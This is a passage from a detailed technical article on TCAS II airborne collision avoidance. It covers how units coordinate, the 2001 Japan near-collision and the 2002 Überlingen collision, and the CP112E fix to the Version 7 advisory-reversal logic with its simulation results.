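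The units repeat their messages, which makes up for most losses. In EUROCONTROL's description, the receiving aircraft notes the prohibition but does not reply, and the sender advises its own pilot without waiting for a reply. The units thus avoid the endless confirmations of the coordinated attack problem. According to SASO's *SADC Aviation Safety Organization Regulations*, which cover southern Africa, a prohibition stays active for six seconds after receipt unless the sender cancels it. With one message a second, at least five in a row would have to fail before the prohibition lapsed. At the loss rate of one in ten assumed earlier, the chance of five failing in a row is one in 100,000.

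Losing the first message matters more, because no earlier prohibition is in force. Suppose the yielding aircraft selects a climb at 35 seconds and its message fails to arrive. At 34 seconds the priority aircraft has received no message, so it chooses from the geometry. If it selects a descent, the two advisories are still compatible. If it selects a climb, the encounter becomes a tie, and the yielding aircraft reverses when the priority aircraft's message arrives. In that case, the lost message has delayed coordination by about a second and caused an otherwise unnecessary reversal for the crew.

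A lasting failure that blocked only messages to the yielding aircraft would be more dangerous. Suppose both units have selected a climb. The yielding aircraft keeps its climb advisory because it receives no message to make it reverse. The priority aircraft receives "do not pass above", but the rules do not permit it to reverse for coordination, so it keeps its climb advisory too. A failure that blocks only messages to the priority aircraft is harmless, because the yielding aircraft still receives the message it needs to reverse.

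Two things limit this danger. The transponder that receives coordination messages also answers the other aircraft's interrogations, so a failed receiver would usually make its aircraft disappear from the other unit's tracking too. And if the aircraft are not separating vertically, the priority aircraft can still reverse direction based on the geometry of the encounter, though that takes time.

If no messages get through, each unit chooses whether to climb or descend using only its own estimate of the encounter geometry, which is least reliable when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude.

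### Three or more aircraft

Encounters with several threats at once account for less than 1 percent of resolution advisories, according to EUROCONTROL. A unit first checks whether moving in one direction would avoid all the threats. If its aircraft can safely pass below them all, for example, it can order a descent. If no single direction works, it can combine two prohibitions, "do not climb" and "do not descend", to keep its aircraft level between the threats. A pilot already in level flight hears "monitor vertical speed" and sees the rates to avoid marked in red on both sides. A pilot who is climbing or descending hears "level off".

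Holding level can be the best choice even when it leaves less vertical separation than the unit's target. Suppose two threats are flying level, one 500 feet above the aircraft and the other 500 feet below. Holding level leaves 500 feet on each side, 100 less than the target at this altitude. Climbing 710 feet would leave 1,210 feet from the lower threat but only 210 from the upper one. The FAA acknowledges that an advisory against several threats may not achieve the desired separation from all of them.

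With three aircraft, coordination still works pair by pair. If all three have TCAS II, the middle one can send "do not pass below" to the aircraft above and "do not pass above" to the aircraft below. The outer two move away or hold their altitudes, and the middle one holds its altitude.

But even if every pair agrees, the group as a whole may have no solution. For example, three aircraft, Red, Blue and Green, could be flying at the same height. If each unit detects a different neighbour first, Red could claim the position above Blue, Blue the position above Green, and Green the position above Red. Each pair agrees, but no arrangement of heights satisfies all three claims. Each aircraft would have to pass above one neighbour and below the other. A unit holds level in that situation, so all three would stay at the same height.

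This would happen only if the units detected one another in an unlikely order during an already rare kind of encounter, and they can revise their choices as the encounter develops. Version 7.0 added reversals and faster climbs and descents to the advisories available against several threats. Even so, each message rules out one direction for one other aircraft, which fully solves the problem only when two aircraft are involved.

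### The service record

Asmar wrote in 2013 that there were no known coordination failures in TCAS operation, defining a failure as two coordinated aircraft issuing incompatible advisories. The system was already widely used by then, with about 25,000 units aboard aircraft according to an FAA figure reported in *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011).

The record is impressive but limited. Under a literal reading of the definition, every tie would be a failure, since both crews can briefly have an advisory to climb. Asmar presumably meant only clashes that the address rule did not resolve. The record also includes only "known" cases, and a brief clash that ended safely might never prompt anyone to compare the data from both aircraft. Finally, it covers the units' behaviour but not the pilots'. The FAA says pilots manoeuvred opposite to their advisories in the near-collision over Japan in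 2001 and the collision over Überlingen in 2002.

EUROCONTROL's 2025 guide describes the same address rule and a problem with the addresses themselves. Every aircraft should have its own address, but there are reports of rare cases in which a transponder carries the wrong one. If two aircraft with the same address meet, each unit ignores the other aircraft completely. Neither crew receives an advisory, and the units never reach the tie-break, which could not decide between identical addresses anyway.

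### Messages without authentication

TCAS II cannot verify who sent a coordination message. The error check protects against interference but not forgery, and it relies on an address that every Mode S transponder broadcasts. The designers assumed that any properly formed message came from a real aircraft with a real advisory. In principle, a forged prohibition could steer a unit away from the better direction or make two real aircraft choose incompatible directions.

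On 21 January 2025, CISA, the United States government's cybersecurity agency, announced an advisory on two weaknesses in TCAS II that researchers in Italy and Switzerland had reported. The advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025), covers version 7.1 and all earlier versions. It does not discuss coordination messages specifically, but both weaknesses come from the same trust in radio signals.

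False signals can make nonexistent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger unwanted resolution advisories. CISA rates this weakness 6.1 out of 10 (medium severity) and lists no available fix. An attacker could also impersonate a ground station and switch off resolution advisories by lowering the unit's sensitivity. CISA rates this second weakness 8.2 (high severity) and says that a newer transponder or a change to ACAS X removes it completely. The command it exploits was meant to let ground stations adjust TCAS II for local conditions, but EUROCONTROL says that plan never went into operation.

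Both attacks work in a laboratory but need very specific conditions, and CISA considers them unlikely elsewhere. It had received no reports of anyone exploiting them in public. CISA describes both attacks as highly complex, although it scored the complexity of the sensitivity weakness as low.

Authenticating coordination messages would be harder than replacing a transponder, because an older unit could neither sign its messages nor check a signature. A newer unit would have to accept unsigned messages from the older one or lose coordination with it. This constraint also applies to ACAS X. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, allows ACAS X as an alternative that remains fully interoperable with TCAS II version 7.1.

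## Controller against machine: Japan 2001 and Überlingen 2002

TCAS II units coordinate with each other but not with the air traffic controller, who can order either crew to climb or descend. Twice in 17 months, a controller who could not see the units' advisories ordered a crew to descend, and seconds later the crew received an advisory to climb. Each time, the crew descended towards another aircraft that was following its own advisory to descend. Over Japan in 2001, the aircraft missed each other by about 130 feet vertically. Over Überlingen in 2002, they collided, and all 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

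### Two Japan Airlines flights, 31 January 2001

Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 aboard, was level at 37,000 feet on a crossing track. A trainee controller was handling both aircraft under a supervisor. According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, both controllers had forgotten about the DC-10. An automatic alert should have warned them three minutes before the aircraft came too close, but the software projected each aircraft's path as a straight line, and the 747 was turning. The alert came about two and a half minutes late, 56 seconds before the aircraft passed each other.

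The trainee decided to send the DC-10 down to 35,000 feet, but when he gave the order with 44 seconds left, he used the wrong flight number, so it went to the 747. The 747's captain stopped climbing and read the order back with his own flight number, and neither controller noticed. On the recording of that reply, a synthetic voice in the 747's cockpit is already calling "Climb, climb, climb". A second earlier, the DC-10's unit had ordered a descent. The two advisories were complementary, and the trainee's intended order would have agreed with them.

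Both aircraft descended, and for 15 seconds their recorded altitudes stayed within 100 feet of each other. Over about half a minute, the controllers made four more transmissions. Two told the DC-10 to turn, one told a non-existent Flight 957 to descend, and the last told the 747 to climb. Nobody acknowledged any of them. About six seconds before the aircraft passed, the 747's captain pushed the nose down harder, and the DC-10's pilots saw this and pulled up.

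The commission estimated that the aircraft passed 135 metres apart, with a height difference of 130 feet (standard deviation 70 feet). The 747's dive injured 100 people, nine of them seriously. It threw people and drinks carts against the cabin ceiling, and one cart broke through and stayed there. Vertical acceleration in the 747 swung from −0.55 g to 1.59 g, whereas a normal response to an advisory changes it by a quarter of a g. EUROCONTROL's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) attributes the escape purely to chance.

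The captain gave several reasons for continuing to descend. He had already started the descent and reduced the engines to idle, and he feared that pulling up without enough thrust would stall the aircraft. He could see the DC-10. He also assumed that the controller knew the whole traffic situation and had chosen the descent with the DC-10 in mind. The commission found that the 747 could have climbed by trading speed for height. If it had followed its first advisory, it would have been at 37,800 feet when the two aircraft passed each other.

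Working for the same airline did not give the two crews the same understanding of the system, because their manuals differed. The DC-10's supplementary manual explained prominently that the two units choose opposite directions. The 747's mentioned coordination once in several pages of system description and did not mention opposite directions. The airline's general instructions told pilots to follow an advisory immediately unless they considered it unsafe, but did not explain when that might be.

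### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The second event involved a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154, flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots. The aircraft approached each other at right angles over southern Germany at night, both at 36,000 feet, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the Zurich control centre.

One controller was on duty at Zurich while his colleague rested. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of the accident, describes how a late arrival at a nearby airport kept the controller on duty moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system, and technicians had programmed the backup telephones incorrectly. A German controller saw the danger on his screen and called Zurich three times but could not get through.

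The timeline below comes mainly from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau. An instructor in the Tupolev's right-hand seat was in command, another captain was flying, and a copilot with no duties on the flight sat behind them.

| Seconds to impact | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
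| 43 | | | Orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 38 | Instructor tells the pilot to descend | | |
| 36 | Pilot pushes the nose down; unit orders "Climb, climb" | Unit orders "Descend, descend" | |
| 34 | | Captain switches off the autopilot and descends | |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb advisory; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
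| 30 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | | |
| 29 | Instructor acknowledges the repeated order | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 27 | Pilot pushes forward again; descent soon exceeds 2,000 feet per minute | | |
| 22 | | Unit orders "Increase descent" | |
| 20 | | | Reports traffic at two o'clock at 36,000 feet |
| 13 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" | Is busy with the other screen and frequency |
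| 8 | Unit orders "Increase climb"; copilot repeats that it calls for a climb | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller did not learn of either advisory in time to use it. The Tupolev's crew did not mention theirs. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it began, partly because the copilot had only just returned from the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

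### Half of each plan

The advisories were again complementary. The Tupolev was to climb and the Boeing was to descend. In a statement printed among the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, Switzerland cited a simulation showing that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The arithmetic used earlier for two head-on airliners gives a similar result, with each aircraft moving about 735 feet vertically in the 36 seconds available, for a vertical gap of up to 1,470 feet.

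But the controller's instructions were also complementary. He had ordered the Tupolev down and left the Boeing at 36,000 feet. At the moment of impact the Tupolev was 1,110 feet below that level, so it would have passed well clear if the Boeing had stayed there. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev followed the controller's plan while the Boeing followed the units' plan.

In the Japanese case too, even an order sent to the wrong aircraft would have worked if the DC-10 had not also been descending. Six seconds before the two aircraft passed, the 747 had not yet begun its final dive but was already 700 feet below the DC-10's original level.

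In both events, the controller's order came seven or eight seconds before the advisories, which left the unit no time to detect the result. A unit projects an aircraft's measured path, and the Tupolev was still level when its unit selected a direction. Seven seconds after its pilot pushed the nose down, it was descending at about 1,500 feet per minute. If the order and the response had both come seven seconds sooner, the unit would have projected the Tupolev some 900 feet lower at closest approach, and the advisories would probably have been for the Tupolev to descend, as the controller had ordered, and for the Boeing to climb. An order is therefore most dangerous in the few seconds before an advisory, and the controller had no way of knowing that one was about to appear.

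### Why obeying the controller was defensible

According to the FAA's case study, the Tupolev's flight manual called correctly following the controller's instructions "the most important tool" for avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control and pilots' own lookout, but elsewhere told pilots to follow an advisory even against a controller's orders. Flight International reported that Russian regulations of the time also ranked controllers' instructions above advisories.

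The international rules in force in 2001 did not settle the question either. The Japanese Investigation Commission found nothing in ICAO's operating procedures instructing pilots to comply with an advisory or specifying which order to follow if two conflicted. The procedures left the choice to the pilot's "best judgment". ICAO had warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning was in guidance attached to the equipment's technical standards, which pilots had little occasion to read. British, American and European guidance already told pilots to put the advisory first, and the Boeing's operator had based its manual on the American version.

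The information the Tupolev's crew received also favoured descending. The controller's order came first, and he explained the reason and repeated the order when nobody acknowledged it. He then reported traffic at two o'clock and 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was at ten o'clock, on the other side, and had been descending for about 14 seconds. Russia argued in its own statement that the crew were by then at 35,500 feet and were being told of traffic above them, so a climb would have seemed to lead towards it.

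However, the copilot had raised the contradiction within three seconds, and the crew had been watching the other aircraft on their display for nearly two minutes before the first warning. The commander, instructor, copilot and navigator had all received TCAS training. But none of the crew had done the realistic whole-flight simulator exercises in which crews learn to resolve such disagreements together.

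### What the German investigators concluded

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to preserve the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against their advisory. It also named three systemic causes. The rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete, inconsistent and partly contradictory. The management of the Swiss air navigation company had not ensured continuous staffing at night, and it had for years tolerated one controller working while the other rested.

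According to the FAA's case study, the investigators considered that both crews had acted as they were trained to. This is the conflict between separate designers described earlier, except that the incompatibility was in the instructions for using the two units rather than in the units themselves.

Three governments asked for additions to the report, and each found fault mainly outside its own country. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted more on the management of the Swiss company and on teamwork in the Tupolev. Switzerland wanted the report to list a third immediate cause, that the Tupolev had descended through its assigned 35,000 feet at about 1,900 feet per minute instead of levelling off. This is correct but matters little, because the collision happened only 110 feet below the assigned level. If the Tupolev had levelled off perfectly, the gap would have been about as small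 as the one over Japan.

Russia's objection is harder to dismiss. It argued that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the collision because they were on the same frequency and could have heard the controller sending the Tupolev down. But they would have had to abandon their own advisory on a guess about what the other crew would do. The Tupolev's pilot had pulled back on the controls 30 seconds before impact, and his copilot was still urging a climb near the end. If the Boeing had reversed just as the Tupolev's crew changed their minds, both would have climbed. A crew that departs from its half of the paired advisories to compensate for the other crew's mistake must again guess what the other crew will do.

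### Putting the advisory first

The Japanese commission asked ICAO to state that pilots must follow an advisory when it conflicts with a controller's order. It made the request in its final report, dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen. The BFU made the same request on 1 October. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. The change did not entirely satisfy the BFU, and Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) lists its further requests from May 2004, including one for ICAO to clarify the rule and one for the FAA to have the manufacturer reword its guide.

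A simple test of the rule is to suppose that both crews at Überlingen had followed the same one:

| Rule for both crews | Tupolev | Boeing | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advisory | Climbs | Descends | Up to 1,470 feet |
| Keep to the controller's assigned altitude, whatever the advisory | Descends | Stays level | 1,000 feet |
| Obey a new order from the controller, and otherwise follow the advisory | Descends | Descends | None |

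Most people would probably understand "the controller comes first" to mean the last rule, which fails even if everyone obeys it. The controller spoke to only one crew, so the other crew had no new order to override its advisory.

Keeping strictly to assigned altitudes would make TCAS useless, although it would have worked that night. An airliner under air traffic control nearly always has an assigned altitude, so nearly any advisory to climb or descend requires leaving it. TCAS exists for the occasions when the controller has made a mistake. Until the trainee's order, both aircraft over Japan were flying exactly as the controllers had instructed.

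The advisory is also based on better information. The units measure each other about once a second and coordinate their choices, while the Japanese controllers' radar picture was between 2 and 13 seconds old. At 2,500 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs or descends more than 500 feet in 13 seconds. The BFU added that an advisory appears only after other means of separation have failed, when discussing it with the controller could use up the time needed to manoeuvre.

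Pilots must now follow an advisory promptly, even if a controller orders the opposite or they can see the other aircraft. *Near collision over Yaizu* gives one exception, when following the advisory would clearly endanger the aircraft. A pilot who decides not to follow an advisory still must not manoeuvre against it, because the other aircraft is probably moving in the complementary direction.

A crew responding to an advisory must tell the controller as soon as they can, and must refuse a conflicting order with the words "Unable, TCAS RA". Once told, the controller is forbidden by ICAO's procedures to try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is clear of conflict, but can still pass on information about other traffic. The controller also temporarily stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by its manoeuvre, so only one party decides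 each aircraft's path.

Pilots respond to warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground before they follow an advisory, because these dangers could destroy the aircraft whatever the other one does. FlightGlobal reported in 2004 that EUROCONTROL gave advisories precedence over everything except such fundamentals. The exception is sensible, but it can stop the two aircraft's manoeuvres from being complementary. If a ground warning makes one crew climb against a "descend" advisory, the other crew may be climbing as well, and their unit can detect the change only from the first aircraft's movement.

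The precedence rule specifies which order a crew should obey, but it does not ensure that they obey it. It also does not prevent a controller who has not heard about an advisory from issuing a conflicting order. How the software responds when a pilot flies the wrong way, and why it did not reverse the advisories in these two events, are separate questions.

### Showing advisories to controllers

Both investigations recommended sending advisories to the controller's screen automatically. An aircraft's transponder can report an active advisory when a suitable ground radar interrogates it, so the controller doesn't have to wait for the crew to report it. The case for this is strong, because crews in both events reported their advisories late or not at all. The DC-10's crew reported theirs ten seconds after the two aircraft had passed each other, following company instructions that allowed pilots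 to wait until the conflict was over. The 747's and Tupolev's crews never reported theirs, and no rule in Japan required a crew to report an advisory it was not following.

The display would not have prevented either controller's first order, since both came before any advisory. It might have prevented the second order at Überlingen, which came seven seconds after the advisories. The BFU asked for Swiss radar to update at least every eight seconds. With an eight-second update and another two or three seconds of processing, as in Japan, the advisory would have appeared before the second order slightly more than half the time, assuming the advisory began at a random point in the radar's cycle. The controller would also have had to notice it at once.

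The controller's second order may have mattered a good deal. The Tupolev's pilot had pulled back on the controls one second before it began, and he pushed forward again two seconds after it began. If the controller had stayed silent, the crew might have had more time to act on the copilot's objection, although nothing on the recordings shows that they had decided to climb.

The main argument against the display is that it is unclear what a controller should do with the information. Suppose the Japanese supervisor had seen that the 747's advisory was "climb" while the aircraft was descending. If she had repeated the advisory by radio, her information could have been 13 seconds old. A unit that can reverse its advisory might have done so by then, and her message would have contradicted the new one. The safe response is to stay silent, which requires knowing only that an advisory exists. Showing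 its direction too encourages the controller to intervene.

It can also be unclear who is in charge after an advisory appears on the controller's screen, if the controller's duty to separate the aircraft ends when the crew reports the advisory or leaves its assigned path. The crew may not be responding, or the advisory may require no change of path. If the controller steps back too early, nearby aircraft are left without help, but waiting for the crew's report makes the display of little use. New procedures could settle this by requiring controllers to stop giving vertical orders to an aircraft once its advisory appears on the screen, while keeping their other duties.

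Coverage was also a problem. Japan planned to modify the displays at its four area control centres in the 2003 fiscal year, but replacing the radars that would supply the data was to take about ten years, at roughly two sites a year. In Europe, EUROCONTROL was still working on the technology in 2004, and FlightGlobal reported that more work remained. At Überlingen, the controller was looking at a different screen for much of the last half-minute, so an audible signal would have been needed to reach him. He apparently did not respond to the audible conflict alert that sounded 32 seconds before impact.

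### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

The other remedy is to have the autopilot carry out the advisory. Airbus developed such a function, which European regulators first certified on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on, it flies the required climb or descent without pilot input, though the pilot can disconnect it at any time. Otherwise, the instruments guide the pilot through the manoeuvre.

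An autopilot can respond at once and reach the required vertical speed consistently. The Boeing's captain responded in two seconds, faster than the five that the designers allow, but the aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, compared with about three in the standard response. An autopilot can also avoid overreacting, which causes injuries and can carry an aircraft into the path of another.

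An autopilot that follows advisories also changes what happens when a crew hesitates. It starts the coordinated manoeuvre while the pilots discuss which order to obey, whereas a manually flown aircraft continues on its present path. A pilot who prefers the controller's order then has to intervene to stop the manoeuvre.

But neither event strongly supports automatic execution. The 747's captain had switched off the autopilot three seconds before the advisory to obey the controller. The Tupolev's pilot switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second that the advisory appeared. Only the Boeing 757 and the DC-10 still had their autopilots fully engaged, and their crews followed the advisories anyway. Automatic execution would have improved those two crews' responses, but it would not have helped the other two unless the system could take control back from a pilot flying by hand.

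Giving it that power would be a much larger step. The crew may know of an engine failure or see a danger that the unit cannot detect. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a draft circular, states that collision avoidance equipment does not alter or diminish the crew's responsibility and authority for the flight's safety. A system that the pilot could not override would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

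A false advisory is also more serious if the aircraft acts on it immediately. Forged signals could in principle produce unwanted advisories by exploiting the weaknesses that CISA described in 2025. A pilot who obeys the precedence rule would follow such an advisory too, so the pilot is a weak check, though five seconds is sometimes enough to notice that an instruction makes no sense. Slow or mistaken responses to genuine advisories are a more common danger, so the version that flies the manoeuvre but lets the pilot disconnect it seems the better compromise. It would have a greater effect if controllers' last-minute orders did not prompt pilots to disconnect it first.

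## Repairing the advisory when one pilot does not comply

Two TCAS II units can give their crews complementary advisories, but they cannot make either crew comply. If one crew flies opposite to its advisory, the units can make the maneuvers complementary only by reversing both advisories. For example, if one crew descends against a "climb" advisory while the other obeys "descend", the first crew then hears "descend" and the second hears "climb".

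Early versions of TCAS II could reverse an advisory only to break a tie or when the other aircraft did not carry the system, because the designers assumed that TCAS pilots would obey. Version 7, first installed in late 1999, also allowed reversals between two equipped aircraft. Both aircraft in the Überlingen collision carried Version 7, but neither crew received a reversal.

### Why both aircraft kept descending

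Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, list four conditions that Version 7 had to meet before it started a reversal:

- The unit's own aircraft has priority, meaning the lower transponder address.
- The present advisory, if the pilot follows it, will leave too little separation.
- The opposite advisory will leave enough.
- The aircraft are at least 100 feet apart vertically.

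The priority condition stops both units from reversing independently, and the 100-foot condition prevents a reversal just as the aircraft cross in altitude. But together they can block a reversal when the crews most need one.

The two airliners from the earlier example are again flying head-on at 30,000 feet. The first aircraft's unit issues an advisory to climb, but its pilot descends at 1,500 feet per minute on a controller's order. The second pilot follows an advisory to descend at the same rate. With 20 seconds left, the aircraft are still at the same height and on course to collide.

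The first aircraft's unit calculates how large the gap between the aircraft would be if its pilot obeyed from now on. It allows two and a half seconds for the pilot to respond and six more to turn the descent into a climb, and predicts a gap of about 720 feet. That is more than the 600-foot target, so the unit keeps the "climb" advisory.

The second aircraft's unit makes the same assumption about its own pilot, correctly in this case, so it predicts a collision. If its aircraft must yield, the unit is not allowed to start a reversal. If its aircraft has priority, the 100-foot condition prevents the reversal. Chabert (2004) explains in *SIR Final Report*, a study for EUROCONTROL, that a descending aircraft could receive a reversal to "climb" only if it was at least 100 feet above the other. The unit can still order a faster descent, but this fails if the other aircraft also descends faster.

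At Überlingen the Tupolev had priority. Kuchar and Drumm found that, until the last few seconds, its unit predicted that the climb would give adequate separation. They also concluded that the two aircraft would probably have collided even if the Boeing had had priority, because the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

In an encounter over Belgium in July 2001, one aircraft climbed past its assigned level towards another, and the controller ordered it back down. It kept descending after its crew received an advisory to climb, while the other crew obeyed an advisory to descend. When Chabert replayed the radar data through Version 7, the reversals came too late, one second before the closest approach, where the vertical gap was 108 feet.

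Engineers had found the flaw before the accidents. A European monitoring project described it in April 2000, nine months before the near-collision over Japan. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator* (Chludzinski, 2009) reports that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had also raised concerns about the reversal logic, but too late to change Version 7. RTCA, the American body that writes the TCAS standard, dissolved the responsible committee in 2001. American analysts could not begin work on the European remedy until the committee reconvened in 2004.

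### An estimate built on two events

Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar report an estimate of how often the flaw would cause a collision in Europe in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2006). One major airline had two late or missing reversals between April 2001 and May 2002. It flew 30,190 hours a month, or about 423,000 hours over the 14 months, which gives 4.7 events per million flight hours.

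European aircraft flew about 12.5 million hours a year, so the same rate across the continent would mean 59 events a year. The analysts estimated the probability of a collision in each event at 0.0046, based on the observed incidents and the dimensions of a near mid-air collision. The expected rate is therefore 0.27 collisions a year, or about one every four years.

Two events are very little evidence for a rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval is correspondingly wide:

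| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per million flight hours | 0.57 | 4.7 | 17 |
| Events per year in Europe | 7 | 59 | 213 |
| Years between collisions | about 30 | about 4 | about 1 |

The last row treats the collision probability as exact, although it too came from a small number of incidents. An earlier simulation using about 600,000 flight hours of French radar data gave a similar rate of 3.3 per million hours, but that amounts to only two encounters.

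The central estimate may be too high. It implies 2.2 collisions per 100 million flight hours from this flaw alone, while Kuchar and Drumm put the worldwide rate of mid-air collisions for passenger jets, from all causes, at one per 100 million. Their figure is a ten-year average that includes years before TCAS II was compulsory in Europe, so the comparison is rough. But the case for a repair did not depend on the exact number, because by 2006 analysts knew of 12 such incidents, and Zeitlin and colleagues observed that monitoring had found them everywhere it was carried out.

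### Why the first repair fixed only half the cases

The European team drafted a remedy in 2000, called Change Proposal 112 (CP112). It made each unit compare its own aircraft's movement with the advisory. If the aircraft was moving the wrong way, the unit could consider a reversal earlier and under looser conditions than Version 7 allowed.

But it could start the reversal only if its aircraft had priority. Priority depends on transponder addresses, which have nothing to do with which pilot disobeys, so CP112 could help in only half of these encounters. Abolishing the priority rule would have solved this, but Chabert considered it a major change that could cause trouble with units already in service.

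The enhanced proposal, CP112E, kept the priority rule but changed how the unit makes its prediction. When a unit detects that its own aircraft is moving against the advisory, it projects the actual rate of climb or descent instead of assuming compliance. In the example above, the first aircraft's unit would predict a gap of zero rather than 720 feet, and would reverse its advisory if it had priority.

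For encounters where the compliant pilot's aircraft has priority, CP112E added another test. The unit projects both aircraft's current paths to their closest approach and checks for a predicted vertical gap of less than 120 feet. Both aircraft must be climbing, or both descending, at more than 1,000 feet per minute, and they must be within 600 feet of each other vertically. The test must succeed in at least two of the last three one-second updates, so a single bad measurement cannot cause a reversal.

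CP112E also relaxed the 100-foot condition further than CP112 had. If enough time remained, a unit could order a climb even when the other aircraft was level with its own or slightly above it. The unit on the aircraft with priority, whichever aircraft that was, could therefore start the reversal if it detected that its own pilot was disobeying or that the two aircraft were moving together.

In one of Chabert's simulated encounters, an aircraft without a working TCAS descended from 36,500 feet towards another at 36,300 feet, whose TCAS unit ordered a descent. Under Version 7, they had a near mid-air collision. Under CP112E, the unit changed its order to a climb 20 seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft passed more than 1,000 feet apart. The result was the same when both aircraft had a working TCAS, regardless of their addresses.

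A reversal that comes too soon reaches a compliant pilot who has only begun to manoeuvre, and one that comes in the last four seconds before the closest approach is useless. CP112E therefore waits at least ten seconds after the first advisory before reversing it, and does not reverse it in those last four seconds. This leaves 21 seconds for a reversal at 30,000 feet, where the first advisory comes 35 seconds before the closest approach, but only one second close to the ground, where it comes 15 seconds before.

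Kuchar and Drumm say the changes would have produced reversals at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. Chabert says only that they could have made a reversal possible. A reversal would still have needed both crews to cooperate, but the Tupolev's crew would no longer have had contradictory instructions, because the controller and the unit would both have been calling for a descent. The Boeing's crew would not have had to guess what the other crew would do, because a reversal changes both crews' instructions.

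### What the simulations found

Several teams tested CP112E on millions of computer-generated encounters. They measured the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. In these simulations, a "non-responding" pilot ignored the advisory and flew the path already planned for the encounter, which was sometimes the opposite of the advised maneuver.

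The table combines results from Chabert and from Zeitlin and colleagues. MITRE, an American research organisation, used about 1.09 million encounters in each run. Lincoln Laboratory used 1 million for the European model and 1.14 million for the ICAO model. The French firm Sofréavia developed the proposal.

| Team and encounter model | Both respond: Version 7 | Both respond: CP112E | One responds: Version 7 | One responds: CP112E |
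|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, United States | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, Europe | 2.0% | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, ICAO | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| Sofréavia, Europe | 2.3% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| Sofréavia, ICAO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% |

CP112E reduced the risk in every comparison. When one pilot did not respond, the reduction was between 12 and 36 percent. The absolute risk figures are less reliable, because two teams using the ICAO model, which does not represent any real airspace, got results for Version 7 that differed almost fourfold.

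Many encounters in these models do not involve the flaw. Lincoln Laboratory therefore also ran 250,000 encounters designed to trigger it, and CP112E prevented 46 percent of the near mid-air collisions that occurred under Version 7. The reduction was about 50 percent in most altitude layers but only 24 percent in the lowest, where the unit has little time to detect that a pilot is not complying.

The table also shows that the repair removes only a small part of the risk added by a non-responding pilot. In Lincoln Laboratory's European model, one such pilot raised the risk ratio from 2.0 to 23.1 percent, and CP112E lowered it only to 20.2 percent. The repair helped even less when pilots took nine seconds to respond and then climbed or descended at only 500 feet per minute. In that case, it prevented about 10 percent of the near mid-air collisions in the encounters designed to provoke the flaw.

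The change also helps when the other aircraft has no TCAS. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Reversal* (2025), the unit now reverses its advisory if both aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction. Lincoln Laboratory had recorded such an encounter near Boston in April 2005. One pilot obeyed an advisory to descend while the pilot of an aircraft without TCAS also descended, probably after seeing the danger. The aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 0.3 nautical miles horizontally, and the reversal arrived as they passed.

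### The cost to pilots who comply

A unit that reverses more readily will sometimes reverse when it should not. Zeitlin and colleagues compared the rate of near mid-air collisions that would occur with the old logic but not with CP112E to the rate that would occur with CP112E but not with the old logic.

If every pilot complied, the old logic was slightly safer. Keeping it would cause about one avoidable near mid-air collision in 10 trillion flight hours, and upgrading would cause about one in 10 billion. As compliance fell, the risk from keeping the old logic rose to as much as 5.2 per billion hours, while the risk from upgrading never exceeded one per billion. The two risks were equal at a compliance rate of about 99 percent.

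A stress test by Lincoln Laboratory showed where the harm comes from. It used about 8.4 million encounters from an FAA simulator that timed the aircraft's manoeuvres to create the worst possible situations for TCAS. By then the change was part of Version 7.1, the next release of the software. Chludzinski counted the encounters in which the old and new versions had different outcomes:

| | Near mid-air collisions prevented | New near mid-air collisions |
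|---|---|---|
| Both pilots respond | 0 | 23 |
| One pilot does not respond | 648 | 40 |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 223 | 18 |

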